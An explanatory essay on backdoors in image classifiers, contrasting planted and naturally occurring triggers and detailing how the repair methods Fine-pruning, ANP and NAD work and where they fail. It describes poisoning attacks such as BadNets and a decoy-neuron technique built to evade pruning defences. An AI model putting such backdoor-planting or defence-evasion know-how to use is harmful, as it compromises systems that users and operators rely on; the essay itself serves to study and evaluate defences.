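# Why backdoor removal methods such as ANP and NAD leave inherent backdoors in place

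## Injected and inherent backdoors: definitions and measures

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a weakness that lets anyone who knows a particular change to the input, called the trigger, get a wrong answer of their choosing, while the model still answers ordinary inputs correctly. In the usual example, a driving system recognizes stop signs reliably until somebody puts a small sticker on one, then misclassifies it as a speed limit sign and drives on. Research began with attackers who plant the backdoor, mostly by tampering with the training data. Other researchers then developed repair methods, which alter a trained model to remove the backdoor. Two of the best known date from 2021. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), by Wu and Wang, switches off suspect parts of the model. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), by Li and colleagues, retrains the model to match a fine-tuned copy of itself.

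*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that models nobody has tampered with also have working triggers, and that ANP and NAD hardly remove them. The paper calls a planted backdoor an injected backdoor, and a trigger that works on a clean model an inherent backdoor. A clean model is one trained on untampered data by a standard procedure. An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), called inherent backdoors "natural backdoors".

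### Neurons, layers and features

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. It computes these scores using layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks, this function turns negative values into zero. Each layer passes its outputs, called activations, to the next layer. In a convolutional network, the most common design for images, a neuron slides a small window of weights across the picture and outputs a coarse map of where the pattern matching those weights occurs.

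Researchers call that pattern a feature. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to low-level features such as edges, colours and textures, and those in later layers to larger structures such as a wheel or an ear. Training adjusts weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low score. This procedure doesn't favour the features a person would use, so a texture that happens to accompany one class in the training pictures lowers the loss just as well as the shape of the object.

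### Triggers and how to measure them

BadNets, the simplest attack on images, works as follows. The attacker pastes a small coloured square onto some training images, gives these images the label that the trigger is to produce (the target label), and mixes them back into the training data. A model trained on the mixture learns its ordinary task and, along with it, the rule that the square means the target label. Tao and colleagues write the pasting as

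x' = (1 - m) * x + m * d

Here x is the original image, x' is the image with the trigger, and d is a pattern of the same size as the image. The mask m contains values between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. A value of 0.2 gives a mix of 80% original and 20% pattern. For a square patch, m is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else.

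Clean accuracy is the percentage of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target label. Tao and colleagues compute the ASR of a universal backdoor, which works on images of all classes, over the whole test set. For a label-specific backdoor, which works on a single victim class, they count only images of that class. If the count for a universal backdoor includes images that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect would still have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would be about 0.1%.

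Someone who did not plant a trigger has to search for one. Trigger search, or trigger inversion, leaves the model's weights alone and treats m and d as the unknowns. Starting from some initial values, the search adjusts them step by step to minimise

L(f(x'), y_t) + λ · k · (s / β)^b

where f is the model, L the loss, y_t the target label and s the size of the change. The first term falls as more images go to the target label. The second is a penalty with b greater than 1, which climbs steeply as the size approaches or passes the bound β; λ and k set its weight. For most trigger types Tao and colleagues searched with only 300 images per ImageNet model and 100 per CIFAR-10 model, and then measured ASR on the full test set. A trigger fitted to those few images alone would have scored badly there.

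Trigger search also makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. An original-trigger test takes the trigger known before the repair and measures its ASR on the repaired model. A new-trigger test searches for a trigger again on the repaired model. The new-trigger test is harder to pass because a repair may disable one patch but leave a slightly different one working.

### What the defender knows

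ANP and NAD are meant for a defender who has downloaded a trained model and has a small set of clean images. This defender has no access to the original training data and does not know what the trigger looks like, which label it targets, or whether there is a backdoor at all. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models for program code, describes much the same position for defences applied after training, where the defender has a small clean subset of data and any label could be the target.

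Such a defender can check clean accuracy before and after a repair but cannot run the original-trigger test for an injected backdoor, because only the attacker (or a researcher playing the attacker) has the trigger. A repair method must therefore rely on an assumption about how a backdoor appears inside a model, and these methods were designed with injected backdoors in mind.

### Four conditions, none of them about origin

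Tao and colleagues set four conditions for a backdoor vulnerability. The first, functionality, requires the model to be accurate, defined as having an average loss on ordinary inputs no greater than a small threshold. Exploitability means that the model assigns an input with the trigger to the intended target label. Trigger uniformity requires a single transformation, g, to cause this for most clean images of the victim class, or of all classes if the backdoor is universal. The formal definition combines exploitability and uniformity in one inequality, which requires the average loss of f(g(x)) against the target label to be below a second threshold. The last condition, human perception stability, is that a person would classify g(x) as they classify x, even if they notice the trigger. For example, a person would still classify a photograph of a dog as a dog if it had a small, clearly visible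 yellow patch.

All of these are tests of a finished model and a transformation, and none refers to the training data or an attacker. Tao and colleagues say they left these out deliberately. They compare this with software security, where a flaw in a program counts as a vulnerability whether a saboteur planted it or a programmer made a mistake. They use origin only afterwards, to classify backdoors as injected or inherent.

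No formula exists for whether a person would still see the original label, so Tao and colleagues instead require the distance between x and g(x) to be at most β. They take β from the attack literature, which means an inherent trigger counts as valid if it is no larger than the injected trigger of the same type. This keeps the comparison fair, but it also lets inherent triggers change an image as much as the original attacks did. In the composite attack, for example, half of the picture comes from an image of another class. People probably would not always give such a picture its original label, and Tao and colleagues find it unsurprising that these triggers nearly always succeed.

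### Four classes of image trigger

Tao and colleagues classified eleven published attacks on image models by the distance that each attack keeps small.

| Class | What stays small | Injected attacks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of changed pixels (L0 norm) | Patch; dynamic and input-aware (pattern and position vary with the image); composite (half of another image) |
| II | Overall pixel distance (L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes) | WaNet (slight warping); invisible (a text string encoded as faint noise) |
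| III | Largest change to any pixel (L∞ norm) | Blend (a transparent overlay); reflection (as if through glass); SIG (faint stripes) |
| IV | Distance between features (L2 norm) | Filter (Instagram-style colouring); DFST (a sunrise look made by a generative network) |

A patch (Class I) can turn a pixel from black to white but can change only a few pixels, whereas a blend (Class III) can change every pixel but only slightly. Both fit the mask equation given earlier, with a bound on the number of non-zero entries of m for Class I and on its largest entry for Class III. A colour filter (Class IV) changes almost every pixel, many of them strongly, so neither bound suits it. Instead, a separate, ready-made network called an encoder converts both versions of the image into features, and the bound applies to the distance between those features.

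Injected and inherent Class I backdoors can look alike, as two patches show. The injected patch comes from an ImageNet model poisoned in an earlier study and covers 4.6% of the image, about 48 by 48 pixels out of 224 by 224. Tao and colleagues found the inherent patch by search on VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, using the untampered copy on PyTorch's official website. This patch covers 0.9% of the image, about 22 by 22 pixels. When stamped on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, it sends 93.82% of them to the target label.

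An attacker with a copy of this clean model can get a small, reliable patch without poisoning, and VGG16 is no exception among the models Tao and colleagues examined. They also conclude from the patch sizes that the inherent backdoor is easier to exploit than the injected one, which goes a little far. The poisoner had no particular need to make the injected patch tiny, while the search was designed to keep its patch small.

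### Are these just adversarial perturbations?

Readers who know the literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model, may find this patch familiar and regard "inherent backdoor" as a new label for an old finding. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single, barely visible pattern to natural images changes a clean network's answer on most of them. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) described printable patches that make ordinary classifiers, including VGG16, report any class the attacker selects, whatever else is in the scene.

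Tao and colleagues reply that universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) are a narrower concept. They say a UAP has no specific target label, stays within an L∞ bound and acts only on input pixels, so it cannot represent patches, warping or composite triggers. In the 2022 version, they add that UAPs must be imperceptible.

Universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) can have target labels, contrary to what Tao and colleagues say. *UPSET and ANGRI* (2017) aimed to produce one universal perturbation for each class that would push any image from another class into it. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) found targeted UAPs that were almost imperceptible and easy to generate. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), targeted UAPs moved 66.57% of images to the chosen label,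 averaged over ten target classes, against 52.0% for an older method. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that even untargeted UAPs tend to push most images towards one label. Label-specific backdoors also have a counterpart. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) moves a chosen source class to a chosen "sink" class, and *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) mentions patches that redirect only certain classes. The double-targeted paper is one of the two that Tao and colleagues cite when they describe UAPs as having no target.

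The L∞ bound is not essential either. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that the original perturbations also worked under L2 bounds. In any case, Class I most closely resembles the adversarial patch, which is visible, targeted and confined to a small area. A fixed patch found by search on a clean VGG16 is an adversarial patch. The 2017 patches arguably met a stricter requirement, since they had to work anywhere in the scene and after being printed and photographed.

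Tao and colleagues also tested a method that certifies models against L∞ UAPs, meaning that it guarantees a correct answer for any perturbation within the bound. Certified accuracy was 66% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 41% on CIFAR-10. Both figures dropped to 0% when a Class I inherent trigger was added to the inputs. The experiment distinguishes small changes to many pixels from large changes to a few, but it doesn't distinguish inherent backdoors from adversarial patches. Tao and colleagues report that the method's designers concede it does little against injected patches such as BadNets either.

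The argument for defining inherent backdoors more broadly than universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) is stronger when the trigger is a rule rather than a fixed pattern. A UAP is one set of pixel changes added to every image. A colour filter, or a dynamic trigger that computes its pattern and position from the image, changes different pixels by different amounts in each image, so no single additive pattern can reproduce it. Only the broader definition covers these triggers. If they are called universal adversarial transformations instead, the dispute is only about terminology.

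Chen and colleagues defend the distinction on other grounds. They describe a UAP as an artificial pattern optimised against a trained model, and a natural trigger as a feature of the training data that the model has learned to associate with a label. They also find their triggers by optimisation, but argue that the search uncovers associations that already exist. This is plausible for program code, because the triggers they consider are names of variables and functions that occur in real programs. For a 22-by-22 patch of coloured pixels, the argument needs evidence that the patch corresponds to something in the training images. The four conditions don't provide that evidence, because they don't consider where a trigger comes from.

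## How Fine-pruning and ANP choose which neurons to remove

Pruning a neuron removes it from the network, usually by setting its weights to zero. If a trigger works through a small group of neurons, pruning that group should disable the trigger and leave the rest of the model intact. A researcher who knows the trigger can find the group by recording which neurons respond to triggered images, but a defender has only clean images and must find it without the trigger. Fine-pruning selects neurons with low activity on clean images, and ANP selects neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their own weights.

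### Fine-pruning and the dormant neuron

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on an observation in *BadNets* that images with the trigger activate neurons that are dormant (with output at or near zero) on clean images. Liu and colleagues saw the same in a face recognition model triggered by a pair of sunglasses and a speech recognition model triggered by a noise pattern. Their explanation is that a network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and training on poisoned data makes some of the unused ones respond to the trigger.

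The defender therefore runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then prunes neurons one at a time, from least to most active, checking clean accuracy after each removal and stopping when it falls below a preset limit. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model by training it briefly on clean data at a low learning rate, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

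In practice, the first neurons pruned respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them changes neither accuracy nor ASR. The next ones respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and removing them makes ASR collapse. Pruning stops once it starts removing neurons needed for clean inputs and accuracy drops. The defender cannot measure ASR, so they rely on the backdoor neurons being gone by then. In the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, ASR collapsed once they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. With the loss of accuracy limited to about four percentage points, pruning alone cut ASR from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic sign model whose trigger was a sticky note.

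Fine-tuning without pruning left ASR at 43.5% for speech and 92.1% for traffic signs, while pruning followed by fine-tuning left it at 2% and 28.8%. The traffic sign attack is harder to defeat because it counts any wrong answer as a success. Fine-tuning alone did worse on these two models because it adjusts a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the training images. A neuron that outputs zero on all clean images does not affect that loss, so its weights stay as the attacker left them. The face model does not fit this explanation. Its ASR fell from 100% to 0% with fine-tuning alone, and was also 0% with pruning and fine-tuning, so its backdoor must have depended on weights that fine-tuning on clean images does adjust.

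All of this assumes that the backdoor is in neurons that clean images don't activate. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can break this assumption. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, trains the smaller network on poisoned data, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys, with biases low enough to keep them dormant. A defender who ranks neurons by activity removes the decoys first. On the face model, ASR did not fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. On the speech model, cutting ASR to the earlier 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Fine-tuning helped because clean images now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, and the full procedure reduced ASR to 0%, 0% and 36.6%.

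The attack also shows that the assumption is unreliable in general, because a backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own. Liu and colleagues point out that it can work by suppressing neurons that clean images activate, or by activating a neuron much more strongly than clean images do. Ranking neurons by their average activity on clean images would miss both kinds of backdoor.

Fine-pruning also did poorly in later tests on attacks not designed to evade pruning. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), Li and colleagues reported that it left an average ASR of 67.00% over six attacks, and that more clean data barely helped. They attribute this to the last layer, where benign and backdoor neurons were highly blended. In *TARE* (2026), Xu, Xu and Zhu ran plain fine-tuning, Fine-pruning and NAD on CIFAR-10 models carrying four kinds of injected backdoor other than BadNets. Only 1 of the 69 repairs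 reduced ASR to 5% or less.

### Perturbing neurons instead of images

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) keeps the idea of dormant backdoor neurons but looks for them by measuring how much damage a small change to each neuron could do, rather than how active the neuron is.

Wu and Wang rescale a neuron's weights and its bias by separate small amounts, δ and ξ, so that its output becomes

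h = σ((1 + δ) · (w · h_prev) + (1 + ξ) · b)

where w is the neuron's weights, h_prev the outputs of the previous layer, b the bias and σ the simple function that the neuron applies to the sum. With δ = 0.1, for instance, all the weights of that neuron grow by 10%. Each neuron has one δ and one ξ, however many weights it has. ResNet-18, the convolutional network in most of their experiments, has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons, which is one reason why a few hundred clean images are enough to work with.

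The next step is to find the most harmful values. Over all neurons at once, ANP solves

maximise L((1 + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

Here L is the average loss on the defender's clean, correctly labeled images, and ε is the perturbation budget. This resembles constructing an adversarial example, except that it changes the network instead of the images. The usual solver is projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

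Wu and Wang applied this to three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. One was benign, one had a BadNets backdoor, and one had an input-aware backdoor, where the trigger varies from image to image. Both attacks targeted class 0, "plane". All three models made more errors with a larger budget, but the backdoored models made more errors than the benign one at every budget.

The kind of error differed too. Most of the images that the backdoored models misclassified were assigned to class 0, although none carried a trigger. The benign model assigned far fewer images to class 0 and tended towards a different class, such as class 3. Changing the network can therefore bring out the planted behaviour without the trigger, and ANP is based on this observation.

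Wu and Wang tested whether class imbalance, rather than the backdoor, could explain the BadNets model's sensitivity to perturbation. BadNets relabels 5% of the images in every other class as "plane", so the poisoned training set has 7,250 images labelled "plane" and 4,750 in each of the other nine classes. A model trained on such a set might lean towards "plane" whenever it is perturbed. To check this, they trained a second benign model on a set with the same imbalance but with genuine extra images of planes. Under perturbation, its error rate was close to that of the first benign model, and it classified far fewer images as "plane" than the BadNets model did. A model with a SIG backdoor (faint stripes) also made most of its errors towards the target label, even though SIG leaves the class sizes equal. These results are good evidence that the backdoor causes the sensitivity, though they come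 from one architecture and one small dataset.

### Why would a dormant neuron be sensitive?

According to Wu and Wang, a neuron that belongs to the backdoor outputs roughly zero on clean images. Rescaling its weights and bias in the right direction raises this output, as if the trigger were present. The neuron passes this signal on, and the model predicts the target label. They conclude that neurons sensitive to adversarial perturbation are strongly related to the injected backdoor.

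The arithmetic supports this only in part. Suppose σ is the common function that turns negative values into zero, and ε is 0.4, the budget used in most of the repairs. If the weighted input is 1.0 and the bias is −1.2, the sum is −0.2 and the neuron outputs zero. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the neuron becomes active. But this works only if the weighted input and the bias have opposite signs. If both are positive, which is the case Wu and Wang spell out, the output can grow by at most 40%, so an output near zero stays near zero. If both are negative, no rescaling within the budget lifts the sum above zero. In those two cases the neuron becomes active only if perturbed neurons in earlier layers send it different inputs. That may well happen, because ANP perturbs every layer together, but then the sensitivity belongs to a path through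 the network and not to the single neuron.

The maximisation perturbs neurons in whatever way raises the loss most, whether or not they are dormant. Turning down an active neuron that recognises wings, for example, can also raise the loss. Wu and Wang acknowledge that some sensitive neurons probably have nothing to do with the injected backdoor, since the benign model also makes errors under perturbation, though fewer. Because sensitivity is a matter of degree, ANP has to use a cut-off to separate the backdoor's neurons from the rest.

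### From sensitivity to a list of neurons

ANP gives every neuron a mask value m. (This m applies to neurons and is unrelated to the m that places a trigger on an image.) A value of 1 keeps the neuron's weights, and 0 sets them to zero. The bias stays in either case, because removing it would cost extra accuracy. Choosing between 0 and 1 for thousands of neurons is too large a search to do directly, so ANP lets m take any value in between while it optimises, and rounds at the end. The objective is

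minimise over m: α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

The first term is the masked model's ordinary loss on clean images. It protects clean accuracy because it rises whenever the mask turns down a neuron that correct answers depend on.

The second is the loss of the same model under the worst perturbation within the budget. It stays high as long as some allowed rescaling of the neurons can make the model misclassify clean images, and falls when the mask turns down the neurons that cause these errors. With ε = 0.4, the perturbation can multiply a neuron's weights by anything from 0.6 to 1.4 if m = 1, and from −0.4 to 0.4 if m = 0. A low mask value thus limits how strongly a neuron can fire, although the perturbation can still change its weights.

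The weight α sets the balance between the unperturbed and perturbed losses. Wu and Wang use 0.2, so the perturbed loss gets four fifths of the weight. Neither term contains a trigger, a target label or a triggered image. The objective also doesn't reward pruning itself, so mask values fall only where lowering them makes the model more stable on clean images.

The optimisation starts with every mask at 1 and repeats the following steps, 2,000 times by default:

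1. Take a batch of 128 clean images and draw random starting values of δ and ξ within the budget.
2. Move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the objective under this perturbation, and clip them to between 0 and 1.

At the end, ANP prunes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength. It does no fine-tuning afterwards, so the remaining weights are unchanged from the downloaded model.

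ANP needs one change for networks with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean from a neuron's values and divides by their spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. If ANP increased a neuron's weights and bias by 40% just before such a layer, the normalisation would cancel the increase. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale and shift instead, and adapt the masks in a similar way.

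The perturbed term is essential. Without it (α = 1), no mask came near 0 and ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation. Wu and Wang also removed neurons in order of mask value, ignoring the threshold. ASR then fell after they had removed about 5% of the neurons, with or without the perturbed term, but without the term clean accuracy soon dropped sharply. So the perturbation mainly separates backdoor neurons more cleanly from useful ones.

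### Results with 500 clean images

The main test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with six attacks and 500 clean images (1% of the training set). One of the two input-aware attacks sends every image to a single target class, and the other sends each class to the next one. The clean-label attack adds its trigger only to images from the target class, after making them hard to classify. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs. ASR was measured with the original triggers and, for attacks with a single target, excludes images of the target class.

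| Attack | ASR before | ASR after Fine-pruning | ASR after ANP | Clean accuracy before and after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97 | 5.34 | 0.45 | 93.73, 90.20 |
| Blend | 100.0 | 65.39 | 0.46 | 94.82, 93.44 |
| Input-aware, single target | 98.49 | 20.73 | 0.88 | 93.89, 92.62 |
| Input-aware, next class | 92.88 | 32.36 | 0.86 | 94.10, 92.79 |
| Clean-label | 99.94 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 93.78, 92.67 |
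| SIG | 94.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 93.64, 93.40 |

On average, ANP lowered ASR by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47 points. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate lowered ASR by nearly as much, 94.55 points, but reduced clean accuracy by 7.04 points. ANP took about four minutes, compared with nearly 24 for Fine-pruning. With only 50 clean images, ANP kept the average ASR at 5.70% or below for all six attacks, but clean accuracy fell to between 85.66% and 89.54%.

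These are strong results for injected backdoors. ANP probably outperforms Fine-pruning partly because it considers neurons in every layer, whereas Fine-pruning considers only those in the last convolutional layer. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Wu and Wang reduced ASR to 0.43% by pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer. When they restricted ANP to the fully connected layer near the output, it pruned 150 neurons, but ASR was still 4.42% and accuracy fell by almost seven percentage points. They conjecture that the neurons behind a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers.

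ANP's results depend heavily on its perturbation settings. Against Blend, the default of one perturbation step with a budget of 0.4 pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.46%. Ten steps with the same budget pruned 296 neurons but left an ASR of 31.34%, even though more steps should find a more damaging perturbation and so identify the backdoor neurons more accurately. One step with a budget of 0.1 pruned 159 neurons and left an ASR of 65.19%. Wu and Wang explain that a weak perturbation doesn't distinguish backdoor neurons from the others, and that a very strong one makes so many neurons sensitive that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. The default works because its perturbation is between these extremes.

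Since a defender cannot measure ASR, Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and using the same settings against the unknown one. They found that any α from 0.1 to 0.6 and any ε from 0.2 to 0.7 worked reasonably well against BadNets. Thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 suited four architectures, although MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller perturbation budget for the optimisation to converge.

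Xu, Xu and Zhu point out that BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, breaks this rule by choosing ANP's threshold using the attack success rate (ASR) on the test set. When they chose the threshold with a method that never uses ASR, ANP's accuracy loss on an essentially unpoisoned model rose from 2.49 to 6.44 percentage points.

### Neuron noise in clean and backdoored models: BAN

The best later evidence on Wu and Wang's observation comes from *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method that uses the same rescaling of weights and biases, there called neuron noise, to detect whether a model has a backdoor. In the plots for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, more noise made the backdoored model assign more images from every class to the target label. The clean model made fewer errors, and the number of images it assigned to that label did not rise significantly.

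The noise alone was too unreliable for a detector. Repeated searches on the same model gave very different results, which Xu and colleagues suspect is due to the random starting point. They added a second step, in which a mask with a penalty on its size separates the features entering the final classification layer into those that give correct answers and the rest. BAN then passes clean images through the noisy model using only the other features, and reports a backdoor if the predictions concentrate on one label.

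Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, 20 for each of three architectures, and it flagged none. It flagged 290 of the 300 models carrying one of five injected backdoors. It also flagged none of the 20 clean models trained on two larger datasets, Tiny-ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. With noise and masking applied, a small fully connected network classified 3,607 of 5,000 clean images as the target label after a BadNets attack, compared with 419 when there was no attack.

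This is much broader support than three ResNet-18 models, and it makes the difference between clean models and models with injected backdoors hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle why the difference exists. Xu and colleagues say that benign models contain no backdoor neurons and that noise on benign neurons pushes answers evenly towards all classes, but Wu and Wang's benign model favoured one class. If BAN finds no backdoor in a model, that means only that neuron noise did not expose one. The model could still have an inherent backdoor, since Tao and colleagues reported 315 of them in 56 normally trained models.

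The same study reran ANP with its default settings, again on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. ANP cut the ASR of BadNets to 2.13%, of the input-aware attack to 0.44% and of Bpp, an attack that subtly reduces the number of colours, to 4.77%. The ASR was still 13.84% for WaNet and 97.24% for Blend, whereas Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% for their own Blend model. Both Blend attacks mix in 20% of a random pattern and poison 5% of the data, but they draw the pattern from different distributions. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.43 points, so ANP seems to have left the useful neurons alone and missed the backdoor's. The failure is not very surprising, because the Blend result in Wu and Wang's own tests varied widely with the number of steps and the budget. But it means the default settings cannot be relied on even for injected backdoors of a kind ANP was designed to remove.

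### What ANP assumes

Wu and Wang state these assumptions, some of them as findings:

- The defender has a small set of clean images.
- Neurons related to the backdoor are dormant on clean images, and a suitable perturbation activates them there.
- Sensitivity to adversarial neuron perturbation is strongly related to the injected backdoor, and distinguishes its neurons from those that clean accuracy needs.
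- Settings chosen against a known attack also work against an unknown one.

The design of the method implies several more:

- The model has a backdoor to remove. ANP has no detection step, and prunes whatever falls below the threshold in any model it receives.
- The backdoor reveals itself on clean images. Both terms of the objective use only these, so a trigger that depends on input patterns absent from them affects the masks only if rescaling neurons can imitate its effect.
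- The backdoor occupies whole neurons that the model can do without. ANP cannot change some of a neuron's weights and keep the others, and it does no retraining that would let the remaining neurons take over lost work.
- The backdoor's neurons are more sensitive than most others. If a trigger works through neurons of ordinary sensitivity, the perturbed loss gives ANP no particular reason to choose them, and if those neurons also serve clean accuracy, the first term of the objective protects them.

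## How NAD retrains a model to match a fine-tuned teacher

NAD retrains all the model's weights with a second model as a guide, rather than removing neurons as ANP does. It aims to align the neurons that respond to the trigger with those used for clean images.

NAD builds on knowledge distillation, a way of compressing networks by training a small "student" to reproduce what a larger, more accurate "teacher" computes. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) trained students to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly. NAD uses the suspect model as the student and a fine-tuned copy of it as the teacher.

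### The procedure

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This gives the teacher, whose weights then stay fixed.
2. Pass a batch of clean images through both models and compute attention maps after each main block of layers.
3. Adjust the student's weights so that it classifies the images correctly and its maps move closer to the teacher's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few passes through the clean data, then keep the student and discard the teacher.

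An attention map condenses a layer's activations into a single grid. The maps that a convolutional layer's C neurons output are called channels. With F_i as the i-th channel, *Neural Attention Distillation* considers these operators, computed separately at each location:

A_sum(F) = Σ |F_i|

A_sum^p(F) = Σ |F_i|^p

A_mean^p(F) = (1/C) · Σ |F_i|^p

Raising activations to a power p greater than 1 gives more weight to the strongest ones. Suppose a layer has four channels. At one location each channel outputs 1, and at another a single channel outputs 4 while the others output 0. Without the power, the outputs sum to 4 at both locations. With p = 2, the sum is still 4 at the first location but 16 at the second. Li and colleagues use the squared sum by default because they expect it to widen the gap between backdoor neurons and benign ones.

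For each block l, the loss is the distance between the two maps after normalisation:

L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T) / ‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S) / ‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

T stands for the teacher, S for the student, and ‖·‖ for the L2 norm. Because each map is divided by its own norm, only its pattern counts. A student map with the teacher's pattern at twice the strength has a loss of zero. The total loss, averaged over the clean images, is

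L_total = L_CE(F_S(x), y) + β · Σ L_NAD(F_T^l(x), F_S^l(x))

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the sum runs over all blocks. The constant β sets how much weight the loss gives to matching the teacher's maps.

Normalisation also cancels the factor 1/C, so the sum and mean operators should give identical losses. But in a comparison on BadNets, the ASR after five epochs (passes through the clean data) was 6.89% with the plain sum and 12.28% with the plain mean. Unless the code departs from the published formula, that gap is random variation between runs. The ASR was 4.21% with the squared sum and 4.60% with the squared mean, so squaring probably helps, but I see no reason in these results to prefer the sum to the mean.

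Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable limit, which a defender can do without knowing the trigger. With β at 50,000, the student lost more than half of its accuracy. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, so a defender who used one value for every model might do worse.

### Results with 5% of the clean data

Li and colleagues tested NAD on WRN-16-1, a small residual network with three blocks, using 5% of the clean training data. They trained the student for ten epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every two epochs. They augmented the images with random crops, flips and blanked-out squares. They tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 and the reflection attack on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images.

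NAD was compared with fine-tuning under the same settings and with mode connectivity repair (MCR), which trains a path of models between two endpoints and picks one model from that path. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After MCR | After NAD | Clean accuracy before and after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10 | 100 | 17.18 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 85.65, 81.17 |
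| Trojan (trigger derived from the network) | 5 | 100 | 71.76 | 41.25 | 19.63 | 81.24, 79.16 |
| Blend | 10 | 99.97 | 36.60 | 64.33 | 4.04 | 84.95, 81.68 |
| Clean-label | 8 | 99.21 | 75.08 | 32.95 | 9.18 | 82.43, 80.34 |
| SIG | 8 | 99.91 | 9.18 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 84.36, 81.95 |
| Reflection | 8 | 95.16 | 14.38 | 8.76 | 3.18 | 82.38, 80.73 |
| Average | | 99.04 | 37.36 | 25.59 | 7.22 | 83.50, 80.83 |

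NAD did much better than fine-tuning on every attack, with the largest advantage where fine-tuning worked poorly. On the clean-label attack, it even beat retraining on correctly labeled images that carried the attacker's own trigger, a method that left an ASR of 25.23%. But with only 1% of the clean data, NAD's average ASR rose to 35.93%.

The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret because these models started from a low level. Zagoruyko and Komodakis got about 91% on CIFAR-10 from the same architecture. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu found that on PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning and NAD tend to bring poorly trained models to a similar accuracy wherever they start. Models that started 31 points apart ended up within 3.5 points of each other. If WRN-16-1 behaves the same way, the average loss of 2.7 points understates how much accuracy a well-trained model would lose under NAD.

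How the suspect model was trained also affects whether these repairs remove the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu tested fine-tuning, Fine-pruning and NAD on models poisoned with BadNets. When they trained the models with BackdoorBench's usual schedule, the ASR fell to 5% or less in all 33 runs, including the 11 with NAD. When they kept the learning rate constant during that training, it fell that low in only 15 of 33 runs. In a separate setup with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, NAD left a BadNets ASR of about 48% and plain fine-tuning about 37%. The two setups differ in several ways, so it's unclear why the results differ, but NAD doesn't reliably remove even this simple backdoor.

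### Why can the student end up cleaner than its teacher?

NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning left an average ASR of 37.36%, yet the student's was 7.22%. This is partly because NAD trains the student to match the teacher's attention maps only on clean images, which don't include the teacher's response to the trigger. The maps also don't show which channels produced a response. The student can therefore match them without copying what remains of the teacher's backdoor.

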